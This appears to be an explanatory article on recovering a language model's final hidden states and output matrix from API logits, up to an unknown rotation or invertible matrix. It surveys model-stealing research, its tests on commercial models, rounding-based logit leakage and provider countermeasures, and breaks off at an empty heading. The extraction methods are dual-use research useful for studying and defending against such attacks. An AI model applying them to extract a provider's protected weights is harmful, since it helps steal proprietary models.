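# Recovering hidden representations from model outputs: what is known only up to a rotation or an invertible matrix

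## What does it mean to know a representation only up to a transformation?

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). The program converts the text into a long internal list of numbers, called a representation of the text, and then uses a single simple operation to turn that list into the probabilities. Companies that sell access to their models usually keep the internal numbers secret and return only outputs, through a programming interface (API).

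Because the model's last operation is so simple, an outsider who collects enough outputs can work backwards to reconstruct both the internal list of numbers for each text and the table of weights the model applies to that list. The reconstruction matches the original except that it is in unknown coordinates, which may differ from the model's own by a rotation or by a transformation that also stretches and shears, depending on what else the outsider knows about the model.

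### The last step

The hidden state h is a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width. A model computes many hidden states, but here the term means the last one unless stated otherwise. The output matrix W has d columns and one row for each of the m tokens in the vocabulary. The model multiplies W by h to get z = Wh, and the m numbers in z are the logits, the raw scores of the tokens. Each logit is the dot product of one token's row with the hidden state. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all.

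In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) wrote a whole language model in this form, combining everything before the last step into one function from prompt to hidden state. W is a tall, thin matrix. In Meta's LLaMA models, d is between 4,096 and 8,192 and m is 32,000; GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Khilar's (2026) primer, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains that W maps a small space into a large one, and that this difference in size makes the last layer the easy target. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, is enough to exploit it.

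Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities determine only the centred logits, meaning the logits with their mean subtracted. The rest of this section assumes that the observer sees the logits themselves. Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned them all, but the ambiguity described below remains even with this extra information.

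### Identifiability

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if two different values of it never produce the same distribution of data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from a standard textbook and also gives an older one from econometrics. In 1950, Koopmans and Reiersøl supposed that a particular structure had generated the observations, and asked whether any other structure in the same model could have generated them too. An observer of a commercial language model faces the econometricians' question, because one particular W is stored on the provider's computers.

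W and h are not strictly identifiable, as a small example will show, so a weaker notion is more useful. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) defines a next-token prediction model as identifiable up to an equivalence relation if any two parameter settings that give the same distribution are equivalent under that relation. When a set of transformations defines the relation, any two solutions with the same outputs differ only by a transformation from the set. For example, a surveyor who has measured every distance between the towns in a region, but has no compass or landmark, knows the map only up to a rotation and a reflection, and also a shift if nothing marks the origin.

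How much the observer knows depends on the set of transformations. If the set is small, the observer knows a great deal, but if it includes every transformation, the observer knows nothing. The set must also be a group, which means that it contains the transformation that changes nothing, the reverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in turn. Without these properties, "differs only by a member of the set" would not sort solutions into separate classes. Nelson and colleagues include this requirement in their definition and add a tolerance ε, which allows two representations to differ by a small error after the transformation. When ε = 0, the representations must match exactly after the transformation.

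The observer is trying to identify the hidden state a model assigns to a prompt, not the weights that produced it. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) note that the parameters of a deep network typically can't be identified, because the network has more of them than it needs. For example, reordering the units inside a layer, and the weights to match, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Roeder et al. therefore study the function that maps an input to its representation, and they prove that for a large family of models this function is identifiable up to a linear transformation.

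### A model with three tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of two. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let some prompt have the hidden state h = (2, 1). The logits are the dot products of h with each row, which are 2, 1 and 3, and softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67.

Now choose an invertible matrix G, that is, a square matrix whose effect another matrix can undo. Let its rows be (2, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying W by G on the right gives a new output matrix WG with rows (2, 1), (0, 1) and (2, 2). Applying the inverse of G to the hidden state gives G⁻¹h = (0.5, 1). The logits of this altered model are

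- 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2
- 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 1
- 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 3

These are the same logits as before. The logits stay the same for any invertible matrix G and any hidden state h, because (WG)(G⁻¹h) = W(GG⁻¹)h = Wh. An observer who has only the logits therefore cannot tell whether the model has W and (2, 1) or WG and (0.5, 1).

The two accounts differ in the lengths and angles they give for hidden states, as well as in the names of the axes. Suppose a second prompt has the hidden state h′ = (1, −2), with logits 1, −2 and −1. In the original model, h and h′ both have length √5, about 2.24, and are at a right angle, since 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. The cosine of the angle between them, a common measure of how similar two representations are, is therefore 0. In the altered model, h′ becomes (1.5, −2). Its logits are still 1, −2 and −1, but its length is now 2.5, while that of the transformed h is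 about 1.12. The cosine between the two is −1.25 / (1.12 × 2.5), about −0.45, which gives an angle of roughly 117 degrees. A researcher who computed similarities from the original states would report no relation between the two prompts, but one who used the altered states would report that the model represents them as partly opposed.

A rotation preserves more of the geometry. Let R be the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which rotates vectors by about 53 degrees. The inverse of a rotation matrix is its transpose, formed by exchanging rows and columns, so the altered model has the output matrix WR and the states Rᵀh and Rᵀh′.

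The rows of WR are (0.6, −0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1.4, −0.2), and the two states become (2, −1) and (−1, −2). The logits are again 2, 1, 3 and 1, −2, −1. This time both states keep their length of √5, and they are still at right angles because 2 × (−1) + (−1) × (−2) = 0. But individual coordinates can change. The first coordinate of h′ was 1 and is now −1, so anyone who took this coordinate to represent some feature of the text would now read the feature as reversed.

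### Invertible, orthogonal, signed permutation

Three nested sets of transformations recur in this subject. The largest contains all invertible matrices. The next contains the orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles. Each is either a rotation or a rotation combined with a reflection. The smallest contains the signed permutations, which only reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. Poworoznek, Ferrari and Dunson (2021), in *Efficiently resolving rotational ambiguity in Bayesian matrix sampling with matching*, write a signed permutation as the product of a diagonal matrix of plus and minus ones and a matrix that has a single 1 in each row and column.

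Nelson and colleagues use nearly the same three classes. Their middle class, the rigid transformations, also allows a shift of the whole space, but they note that one can usually ignore the shift by assuming that the representations average to zero. They also explain that one rarely tries to narrow the ambiguity further than signed permutations, because the coordinates of a representation have no natural order or sign. For example, if one coordinate tracks how far an object lies to the side of a scene, its values could equally well increase to the left or to the right.

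We can measure how much each set leaves undetermined by counting its free parameters, the numbers needed to specify one member.

| Set | What its members preserve | Free numbers | d = 2 | d = 768 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible | sums and straight lines | d² | 4 | 589,824 | 16,777,216 |
| Orthogonal | also lengths and angles | d(d−1)/2 | 1 | 294,528 | 8,386,560 |
| Signed permutation | also coordinate values, apart from order and sign | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

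GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has width 768, while LLaMA 7B and Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, have width 4,096. At width d, an invertible matrix has d² entries, and almost any choice of entries gives an invertible matrix. The columns of an orthogonal matrix must also have length one and be at right angles to each other. These d(d+1)/2 conditions leave d(d−1)/2 free parameters, one angle for each pair of coordinates. That is one angle in the plane and three in ordinary space. Allowing reflections adds a binary choice but no further continuous parameters.

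Signed permutations form a finite set, so they have no free numbers, but the set can be very large. It has eight members when d = 2, and when d = 768 the number of members has more than 2,100 digits.

Every invertible matrix G can be written as RP, where R is orthogonal and P is a symmetric matrix that stretches or shrinks space by positive factors along perpendicular directions. When those directions do not line up with the coordinate axes, P also shears the coordinates. The d² free numbers in G divide almost equally between the two factors, with d(d+1)/2 in P and d(d−1)/2 in R.

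In the three-token example, R turns the plane by about 18 degrees, and P scales it by about 2.29 in one direction and about 0.87 in the perpendicular direction. The whole change in the cosine, from 0 to −0.45, comes from P. An observer who learned P could multiply WG on the right by P⁻¹ to get WR, leaving only the rotation or reflection unknown. For d = 768, knowing P would determine 295,296 numbers and leave 294,528 unknown. For d = 4,096, it would determine 8,390,656 and leave 8,386,560 unknown. Carlini and colleagues give the same count in round terms, with about d² numbers missing for an unknown invertible matrix and about d²/2 for an unknown rotation or reflection. Khilar likewise finds that knowing the symmetric part leaves d(d−1)/2 numbers free.

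These quantities are small compared with the size of W. The output matrix of LLaMA 7B has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, about 131 million, so an unknown invertible matrix accounts for roughly 13% of that number and an unknown rotation for about 6%. The unknown matrix mixes all the columns of W with one another, so in general the observer can't recover any entry's original value, let alone 87% or 94% of them. The observer does learn many relations among the entries, and these hold in every version of the model that fits the outputs.

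### The rotation problem in psychometrics

Psychologists encountered this ambiguity long before anyone built a language model. Charles Spearman had explained people's scores on mental tests by one general factor. In the 1930s, Louis Leon Thurstone developed multiple factor analysis, which allows for several. Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, wrote the model as x = Λf + u + μ. The vector x holds one person's scores on a battery of tests, and f holds that person's mental factors, which are fewer than the tests. The matrix Λ contains the factor loadings, which are the weights of each factor in each test. The average scores are μ, and u is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain. Λ corresponds to W, and f corresponds to h.

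As in the three-token example, Anderson and Rubin replaced the loadings Λ with ΛA and the factors f with A⁻¹f, which leaves the scores unchanged for any invertible A. To reduce this freedom, they required the factors to be uncorrelated, each with variance one. Only orthogonal matrices preserve this property, and factor analysts call the remaining freedom the problem of rotation. For k factors, it has k(k−1)/2 free numbers. With Spearman's single factor, the formula gives zero and only the sign is undetermined, so the problem arises only with two or more factors.

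The earlier example shows why it worried people. If the rows of W are the loadings of three tests on two factors, the test with loadings (1, 0) depends only on the first factor, the test with (0, 1) only on the second, and the test with (1, 1) on both equally. One might then call the factors verbal and numerical ability. After the rotation R, the loadings are (0.6, −0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1.4, −0.2), so every test depends on both factors and there is no longer a clear reason to use those names.

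Yet both sets of loadings imply the same variances for the three tests (1, 1 and 2, leaving out the unexplained part) and the same covariances (0, 1 and 1). This is because the covariances depend on the loadings only through ΛΛᵀ, and ΛR(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ. Poworoznek and colleagues repeat this algebra for the modern Bayesian version of the model, where the ambiguity also causes a practical problem. An algorithm that draws thousands of plausible loading matrices drifts from one rotation to another as it runs, so averaging the raw draws is useless until someone aligns them.

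Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, recount how Spearman and many others objected to rotating factors at all. Anderson and Rubin showed that every rotation fits equally well under a Gaussian model, which gave the objection a formal basis. Rohe and Zeng quote the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who asks, if the factors can be rotated without consequence, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" The same textbooks that report the result still recommend rotation, because in practice it often makes factors easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng think the practitioners were right to rotate, for reasons that depend on the data not being Gaussian.

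Psychologists had an easier way to narrow the ambiguity from an arbitrary invertible matrix to a rotation, because they could simply require the factors to be uncorrelated. Anderson and Rubin note that one can always rewrite a solution with correlated factors as one with uncorrelated factors and an identical fit, so no set of test scores could contradict this requirement. It appealed to psychologists because one view of mental factors defines them as uncorrelated.

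An outsider could impose the same condition on the hidden states recovered from a language model, which would make their coordinates unique up to an orthogonal matrix. But the result would be a rotated copy of standardised states, with the correlations between coordinates removed, so the angles between states could differ from those inside the model. To recover the model's own hidden states up to a rotation, the outsider needs to know something about the model itself, for instance that it rescales every hidden state to a fixed length just before the output matrix.

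## How do the outputs reveal the last layer up to an unknown matrix?

The logits of a single prompt don't determine W and h, since many pairs of a matrix and a vector have the same product. But the model uses the same W for every prompt, so an observer can learn about W by comparing the logits of many prompts. Suppose the observer sends n prompts and writes the logits of each one as a column of an m × n matrix Q. Let H be the matrix whose columns are the model's hidden states for those prompts. Each column of Q is W times the matching column of H, so Q = WH. The observer knows Q and tries to recover W and H from it.

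### The rank of Q

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. Each column of Q is the sum of the d columns of W, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of the hidden state, so Q has rank at most d, however many prompts the observer sends. For example, LLaMA 7B produces a list of 32,000 logits for each prompt, but every such list lies in a subspace of 4,096 dimensions.

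The same thing happens in the three-token model with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The hidden states (2, 1) and (1, −2) gave the logits 2, 1, 3 and 1, −2, −1. Suppose a third prompt has the hidden state (3, −1), which gives the logits 3, −1, 2. Q now has three rows and three columns, but its rank is 2 because the third column is the sum of the first two. Any further prompt would add another combination of those two columns. Someone who saw only the nine logits in Q could conclude that the model's width is at least 2.

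To conclude that the width is exactly 2, the observer needs two assumptions, which Carlini and colleagues state explicitly:

- H has rank d. The observer must send at least d prompts, and their hidden states must spread over all d dimensions.
- W has rank d. Otherwise the model could change its hidden state in some direction without changing any logit, and that direction would leave no trace in the outputs.

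Carlini and colleagues think each assumption is very unlikely to fail, because the hidden states of all the prompts, or the rows of W for all the tokens, would have to lie in a smaller subspace by coincidence.

Because of rounding errors, the extra columns in real outputs are never exact combinations of the others. The observer therefore uses the singular value decomposition, which writes Q as USVᵀ. The columns of U have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of V. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values, sorted from largest to smallest. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. For the three-token model they are 5, 3 and 0, so the rank is 2. In a real model, rounding turns the zeros into small positive numbers, so the observer finds where the values drop by the largest factor and counts the values before the drop.

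Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on Pythia 1.4B, which has width 2,048. When they sent 1,024 or 1,536 prompts, Q had fewer than 2,048 columns, so all its singular values were substantial. When they sent 2,560 or 3,072 prompts, only 2,048 singular values were substantial. An observer who only wants the width can save effort by collecting the logits of a fixed subset of more than d tokens.

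LayerNorm, which many language models apply just before the output matrix, could in theory break the first assumption. It subtracts the mean of the hidden state's coordinates, which leaves only d − 1 dimensions, and then rescales the result. However, every model with LayerNorm that Carlini and colleagues surveyed also adds a learned constant vector afterwards, which restores the missing dimension.

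An observer can use this detail to learn which kind of normalisation a model has. Subtracting the average logits over all prompts cancels the constant vector, so the rank falls by one if the model uses LayerNorm, but not if it uses RMSNorm, which rescales the hidden state without subtracting the mean. Carlini and colleagues saw this fall in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 12B, which use LayerNorm, but not in LLaMA 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

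### Factoring Q

The decomposition also yields W and H themselves, up to an unknown matrix. Keep only the d large singular values, so that U has m rows and d columns, S is d by d, and V has n rows and d columns. Since the columns of V have length one and are at right angles, VᵀV is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides of Q = USVᵀ on the right by V gives

QV = US.

But Q is also WH, so

US = W(HV).

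H is d by n and V is n by d, so G = HV is a d by d matrix. The observer has computed US from the outputs alone, and US equals WG, the model's output matrix W multiplied by a matrix the observer doesn't know. G must be invertible, because US has rank d and the rank of WG can't exceed the rank of G.

The hidden states follow in two more steps. Substituting WG for US in Q = USVᵀ gives Q = WGVᵀ, and since Q = WH, WGVᵀ = WH. The columns of W are independent, so one can cancel W from both sides. This leaves GVᵀ = H, or

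Vᵀ = G⁻¹H.

Each column of Vᵀ is thus the hidden state of one prompt, transformed by the inverse of the same G.

For the three-token model, US has the rows (3.54, 1.22), (0, −2.45) and (3.54, −1.22). The recovered hidden states are (0.71, −0.41), (0, 0.82) and (0.71, 0.41). Their dot products with the rows of US reproduce all nine logits, apart from rounding. The first two hidden states are at right angles in the original model, but the recovered versions are 120 degrees apart.

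The matrix G = HV depends on the prompts as well as the model, so a second batch of prompts would generally give different coordinates. The observer can avoid this by computing US once and reusing it. For any later prompt with logits z, the observer solves (US)x = z by least squares and gets x = G⁻¹h, with the same G.

The decomposition makes the rows of Vᵀ perpendicular to each other and gives each a length of one. This choice of coordinates is only a convention, like the psychologists' requirement that factors be uncorrelated. Carlini and colleagues also prove that no further queries can determine W exactly if the model is a transformer, the standard design for language models.

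### Tests on open and commercial models

Carlini and colleagues tested the recovery in 2024 on six open models, where they could check the result because the true W is public. They looked for the matrix that brings US closest to W, then computed the root mean square (RMS) of the remaining differences between individual entries.

| Model | True width | Recovered width | RMS error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
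| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

For comparison, the weights of a randomly initialised model differ from the true weights by an RMS of 2 × 10⁻². The errors in the table are about 33 times smaller than this for GPT-2 XL, 50 times smaller for GPT-2 Small, and between 250 and 670 times smaller for the other four models.

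The test could have failed even though Carlini and colleagues used the true W to choose the matrix that aligned US with W, because that matrix has far fewer entries than W. For LLaMA 7B, each column of W supplies 32,000 equations for 4,096 unknowns. If US had been random numbers, the best fit would have accounted for only about 13% of the sum of squares in W, and the error would have been almost as large as the weights. The test therefore establishes that US equals WG to high accuracy, but an outsider cannot use it to find G, because that requires the true W.

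The estimated width is clearly wrong only for GPT-2 Small, where it is 757 instead of 768. Carlini and colleagues computed the model's final hidden states for 10,000 prompts and found that, at the model's default precision, these states covered only 757 dimensions. When they ran the model with 64-bit numbers, the states covered all 768 dimensions, but the smallest dozen or so singular values were far below the rest. GPT-2 Small therefore uses the other 11 dimensions, but so weakly that they are lost to rounding at default precision. The assumption that H has rank d holds for this model in exact arithmetic but fails in practice, so an observer recovers hidden states with 757 coordinates.

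Carlini and colleagues then applied the method to commercial models, with OpenAI's permission. They reconstructed the full logits by adding chosen amounts to the logits of particular tokens and reading the few log-probabilities that the services returned. They found that OpenAI's ada model had width 1,024 and its babbage model width 2,048, and OpenAI confirmed both numbers. They recovered the two output matrices with RMS errors of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴, for about $4 and $12 in fees. For the newer babbage-002 and two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width, to protect the weights. The width of babbage-002 was 1,536, and OpenAI confirmed the GPT-3.5 widths too but asked the team not to publish them.

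Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, described the same low-rank limit at about the same time. They prove that the logits lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, and that the probabilities obey a matching restriction. They call the set of outputs a model can produce the model's image. Any d independent outputs are enough to describe the whole image. An observer who has them usually needs only d logits for a new prompt to calculate the rest, just as the first two logits determine the third in the three-token model.

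Finlayson and colleagues tested open Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, and for each one the singular values dropped sharply at exactly the true width. They also collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the drop came somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th value. They guessed that the real width was 4,096, partly because designers usually choose powers of two and partly because faulty outputs can only add dimensions to Q. For instance, 504 corrupted outputs would make a model of width 4,096 look like one of width 4,600. This explanation is plausible, but they did not identify any corrupted outputs. Carlini and colleagues did recover widths, but OpenAI asked them to keep the numbers secret, so the guess can't be publicly checked against them.

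The limit on the rank of Q applies to predictions of one token at a time. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) measures the singular values of much larger tables, in which each row stands for the beginning of a text and each column for a possible continuation together with the token after it. These tables have about 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations. The output matrix alone doesn't force them to have low rank, because the model computes a new hidden state after each continuation.

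*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) nevertheless treats low rank in such tables as an observed property of modern models. If the rank is at most d at every position in the text, the model is equivalent to a simpler network that carries d numbers forward and updates them with a matrix that depends on the latest token. These d numbers need not be the transformer's own hidden state, so the result does not describe the original model's internals.

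OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, either blocking the recovery or making it more expensive. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that access to token probabilities had become increasingly rare by June 2026. But they found that a service can leak an approximate copy of the output matrix W without returning probabilities, if it returns the full list of tokens in order of probability. If token i ranks above token j in this list, the dot product of the hidden state with row i of W must be larger than its dot product with row j. With enough tokens and prompts, these inequalities confine W to a narrow range. A service can prevent this by returning only a sufficiently short list of the top tokens.

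### What softmax removes

The derivation so far used logits, but an interface that returns numbers usually returns probabilities or log-probabilities. Taking the logarithm of softmax gives log pᵢ = zᵢ − log N, where N is the sum of e^zⱼ over all tokens j. Since log N is not a linear function of the hidden state, a table of log-probabilities doesn't have the form WH.

The difference between two log-probabilities does have that form, because log N cancels:

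log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h,

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the rows of W for the two tokens. The left side is the logarithm of the ratio pᵢ/pⱼ. Every such log-ratio is therefore a linear function of the hidden state.

If we compare d tokens with one reference token, the d log-ratios form a vector Ah, where each row of the d by d matrix A is a compared token's row of W minus the reference token's row. If A is invertible, d + 1 probabilities determine the hidden state up to one unknown matrix, which is the same for every prompt. In the three-token model with h = (2, 1) and the third token as the reference, the log-ratios are −1 and −2. The rows of A are (0, −1) and (−1, 0), so A swaps the two coordinates and reverses their signs.

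In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove this result and use it to compress model outputs, as a step towards recovering hidden prompts. Based on the 2024 estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width, the method would need about 4,600 log-probabilities at each step instead of 100,277. They got better results from d + 100 randomly chosen tokens than from the first d in the vocabulary. They suspect that some of those first d tokens have nearly dependent rows in W, which would make A almost impossible to invert accurately.

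Subtracting the mean log-probability of all tokens from each token's log-probability also cancels log N and gives the centred logits. Let CW be the output matrix with its average row subtracted from every row. The centred logits of n prompts form the matrix CWH, and its singular value decomposition gives CWG and G⁻¹H. If CW still has rank d, the observer recovers the hidden states as well as with the full logits.

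The observer never learns the average row of the output matrix W. Let v be any vector of d numbers. Adding v to every row of W gives W + 1vᵀ, where 1 is a column of m ones. Every logit of a prompt then rises by the same amount, v · h, so softmax returns the same probabilities. For example, adding v = (1, −1) to the rows of the three-token model changes them to (2, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 0). The logits for h = (2, 1) each rise by 1, from 2, 1, 3 to 3, 2, 4, and those for h′ = (1, −2) each rise by 3, from 1, −2, −1 to 4, 1, 2.

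This adds d unknown numbers to the d² in G. For LLaMA 7B, that is 4,096 on top of 16,777,216. The rows of W are m points in d-dimensional space. The logits determine these points up to an invertible matrix, which keeps the origin in place. If only the probabilities are available, the position of the origin is also unknown.

In the special case where moving the hidden state in some direction raises all the logits by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. CW then has rank d − 1, and the observer also loses the hidden state's component along that direction.

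### How rounding exposes the common shift

In exact arithmetic, the common shift can't be recovered from probabilities alone. A user also can't recover it by adding a chosen amount, called a bias, to each token's logit and seeing which token has the highest total, because a common shift never changes which total is highest. But computers round their results, and Chen and Gong (2026) show in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that this rounding can make the shift detectable from which token is chosen.

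The standard 32-bit format for numbers keeps 24 binary digits, so the gap between one representable number and the next doubles at every power of two. The gap is 2⁻¹⁹ (about 0.0000019) just below 32 and 2⁻¹⁸ (about 0.0000038) just above it. Rounding can therefore erase a tiny difference between two totals above 32 that it would preserve below 32, so the outcome depends on how large the logits are.

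In an example from Chen and Gong, a user can distinguish two models with identical probabilities because rounding makes them choose different tokens. The logits of two tokens are 30 and 28 in the first model, and 29.875 and 27.875 in the second. The user adds 2 to the first token's logit and 4 + 3 × 2⁻²¹ to the second's. In exact arithmetic, the second token would win in both models by 3 × 2⁻²¹ (about 0.0000014). In the first model, the totals are at 32, where this margin is less than half the gap between adjacent floating-point numbers. It rounds away, and the first token wins if the program's rule for ties favours it. In the second model, the totals are just below 32, where the margin is three quarters of a gap. It rounds up to a full gap, and the second token wins.

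An observer can build on this effect to find the actual value of one logit for a prompt. That value and the differences between logits give all the logits, and therefore their mean. The mean logit is the dot product of the prompt's hidden state h with the average row of W. Since the observer already has G⁻¹h for each prompt, they can use least squares to fit the mean logit as a linear function of G⁻¹h. The fitted coefficients are the average row of W multiplied by G, and adding them to every row of CWG gives WG.

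Chen and Gong tested the full recovery on TinyStories-260K, a very small language model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and width 64, so W is 512 by 64. They used only the identities of the chosen tokens, and ran the experiment on three independent sets of 96, 192 and 96 random prompts. The singular values gave the correct width each time. To check the weights, they used 256 rows of W to find G and compared the result with the other 256. The RMS error on these held-out rows was between 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. When they left out the average row, which accounts for only 64 of the unknown numbers but affects every entry of W, the recovered matrix differed from W by an RMS of 0.189, more than 150,000 times as much.

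Testing on held-out rows is stricter than fitting G to all of W, because an error that the fit absorbed in one half would show up in the other. Chen and Gong also predicted the mean logits of 64 new prompts from their centred logits, with RMS errors below 10⁻⁶, compared with about 0.9 to 1.2 for a constant guess.

It is less clear how far this extends to commercial models. Chen and Gong ran public models on servers they controlled, and their proof assumes that a prompt always produces exactly the same logits. In a separate test with two Pythia models, changing the number of prompts processed together moved the logits by up to five of the smallest representable steps. Using their method also requires knowing the approximate range of the logits or searching for it.

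They recovered individual logits from a larger model, Qwen3-0.6B, on all 128 prompts through each of three widely used serving programs. But they recovered a full output matrix only from TinyStories-260K, where each prompt took about 14,300 token choices. Almost all of these were used to find the differences between logits, at roughly 27 choices for each token in the vocabulary. At that rate, recovering the full matrix from a model the size of LLaMA 7B would take about 3.6 billion choices.

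Providers can hide the shift by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding the user's bias. Two models whose logits differ only by a common shift then have the same logits before the bias is added, so rounding affects both in the same way. In Chen and Gong's controlled tests, this removed all 2,578 cases in which shifted versions of a model had chosen different tokens. The user can still obtain the differences between logits, which are enough to recover CWG and, if CW has rank d, the hidden states up to G.

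## Why can more queries not remove the unknown matrix?

Many pairs of output matrix and hidden state give the same logits, because (WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh. Knowing how transformers work does not help an observer choose between them, since a transformer can compute G⁻¹h for every prompt. Carlini and colleagues show this by constructing a complete second transformer with the same design as the first but different weights, including a different output matrix. Both models return the same logits for every prompt, so an observer cannot determine which one is answering, however many queries they make.

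The construction depends on which parts the model has, so the paper starts with a simple network and adds the parts of a real transformer one at a time.

### Networks without normalisation

Suppose the last layer before the output matrix W is fully connected, so it multiplies its input u by a weight matrix A to give h = Au. For any invertible matrix G, we can replace A with G⁻¹A and W with WG. The new network has the hidden state G⁻¹Au = G⁻¹h and the logits WGG⁻¹h = Wh. The layers before A stay the same, so both equations hold for every prompt. The design allows training to produce G⁻¹A as well as A.

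A transformer has a more complicated structure, because its layers all share one running vector x, called the residual stream. The stream starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for each token in a table. Each layer reads the stream by multiplying it by an input matrix M, performs some nonlinear calculation, multiplies the result by an output matrix of its own, and adds this to the stream. A change of coordinates in the last hidden state therefore has to run through the whole network:

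- Multiply the embeddings and everything the layers add to the stream by G⁻¹, so that the stream holds G⁻¹x instead of x.
- Multiply every input matrix by G on the right, so that each layer reads (MG)(G⁻¹x) = Mx.
- Replace W with WG.

Each layer receives the same numbers as before, so its nonlinear calculation gives the same result, however complicated it is. The logits don't change either. This holds for every invertible G, so the d² entries of G remain undetermined.

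### What normalisation rules out

Most transformers normalise the residual stream at the input to each layer and again before the output matrix. In its simplest form, normalisation divides a vector by its length, n(x) = x/‖x‖. The construction then fails for a general invertible matrix G, because G changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors.

In the three-token model, let the stream be (2, 1) for one prompt and (1, −2) for another. Normalisation divides both by their length, 2.24. The change of coordinates from the earlier example makes the lengths 1.12 and 2.5, so normalisation divides by those instead. Even after WG undoes G⁻¹, the first prompt's logits are twice as large as they should be, and the second prompt's are about 11% too small. Because the error differs between prompts, no single output matrix can correct it for all of them.

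An orthogonal matrix R avoids this problem because it preserves lengths. This means n(Rᵀx) = Rᵀn(x), so the construction works with R in place of G. Doubling the whole stream would also work, since normalisation cancels the factor of two, but it would leave the normalised state and W unchanged.

*DOTResize* (2025), a method for making models narrower, factors a general invertible matrix into an orthogonal part and a triangular part. The orthogonal part can pass through the normalisation along with the residual stream, but the triangular part can act only after the normalisation, where the next layer's weights absorb it.

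### The learned gain

RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate of the normalised vector by its own learned number, called the gain. Let Γ be the diagonal matrix of these gains, so that a layer reads MΓn(x). (RMSNorm actually divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, not by the length. The two differ by a factor of √d, which we can include in Γ.) Since a rotation mixes coordinates with different gains, multiplying M by R is no longer enough to undo it. Carlini and colleagues multiply M by ΓRΓ⁻¹ instead:

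(MΓRΓ⁻¹)(Γn(Rᵀx)) = MΓRRᵀn(x) = MΓn(x).

Each layer has its own gains, so it needs its own correction. The method works for every R, as long as no gain is zero.

Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, describes the symmetry as only approximate when the gains are unequal, with an error that grows with their spread. The error arises because Han multiplies the next layer's weights by the rotation alone. Using ΓRΓ⁻¹ instead also compensates for the gains and makes the match exact. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) avoids the error by using a version of RMSNorm with a single gain for all coordinates, which commutes with every rotation.

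If the three-token model has gains of 2 and 1 and the stream is x = (3, 4), normalisation gives (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying by the gains gives the last hidden state, (1.2, 0.8). The logits are 1.2, 0.8 and 2. The earlier rotation R, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), changes the stream to Rᵀx = (5, 0). This normalises to (1, 0), and multiplying by the gains gives (2, 0). The corrected output matrix has rows (0.6, −1.6), (0.4, 0.6) and (1, −1), so the logits are again 1.2, 0.8 and 2.

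But the length of the last hidden state has grown from 1.44 to 2. The unknown rotation preserves the lengths and angles of the normalised states n(x), but not those of the states after the gain.

The logits also can't determine the gain and the output matrix separately, because they depend only on the product WΓ. For example, doubling the first gain and halving the first column of W leaves every logit the same. The simplest remedy is to treat WΓ as the output matrix and n(x) as the hidden state. The unknown matrix in the construction is then exactly a rotation or reflection, with d(d−1)/2 free numbers. Recovering the stored W without knowing the gains adds d more unknowns.

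Some models save memory by using one table for both the embeddings and the output matrix. The construction multiplies the embeddings by a rotation but also corrects the output matrix for the gain, so the second model generally needs two separate tables. If the final gains are all different, only signed permutations keep the two tables equal. An observer who knew that the model shared its table could therefore rule out almost every rotation in principle. In practice, they would need to learn about the embeddings, which affect the outputs only through all the layers of the network.

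### The small constant and the subtracted mean

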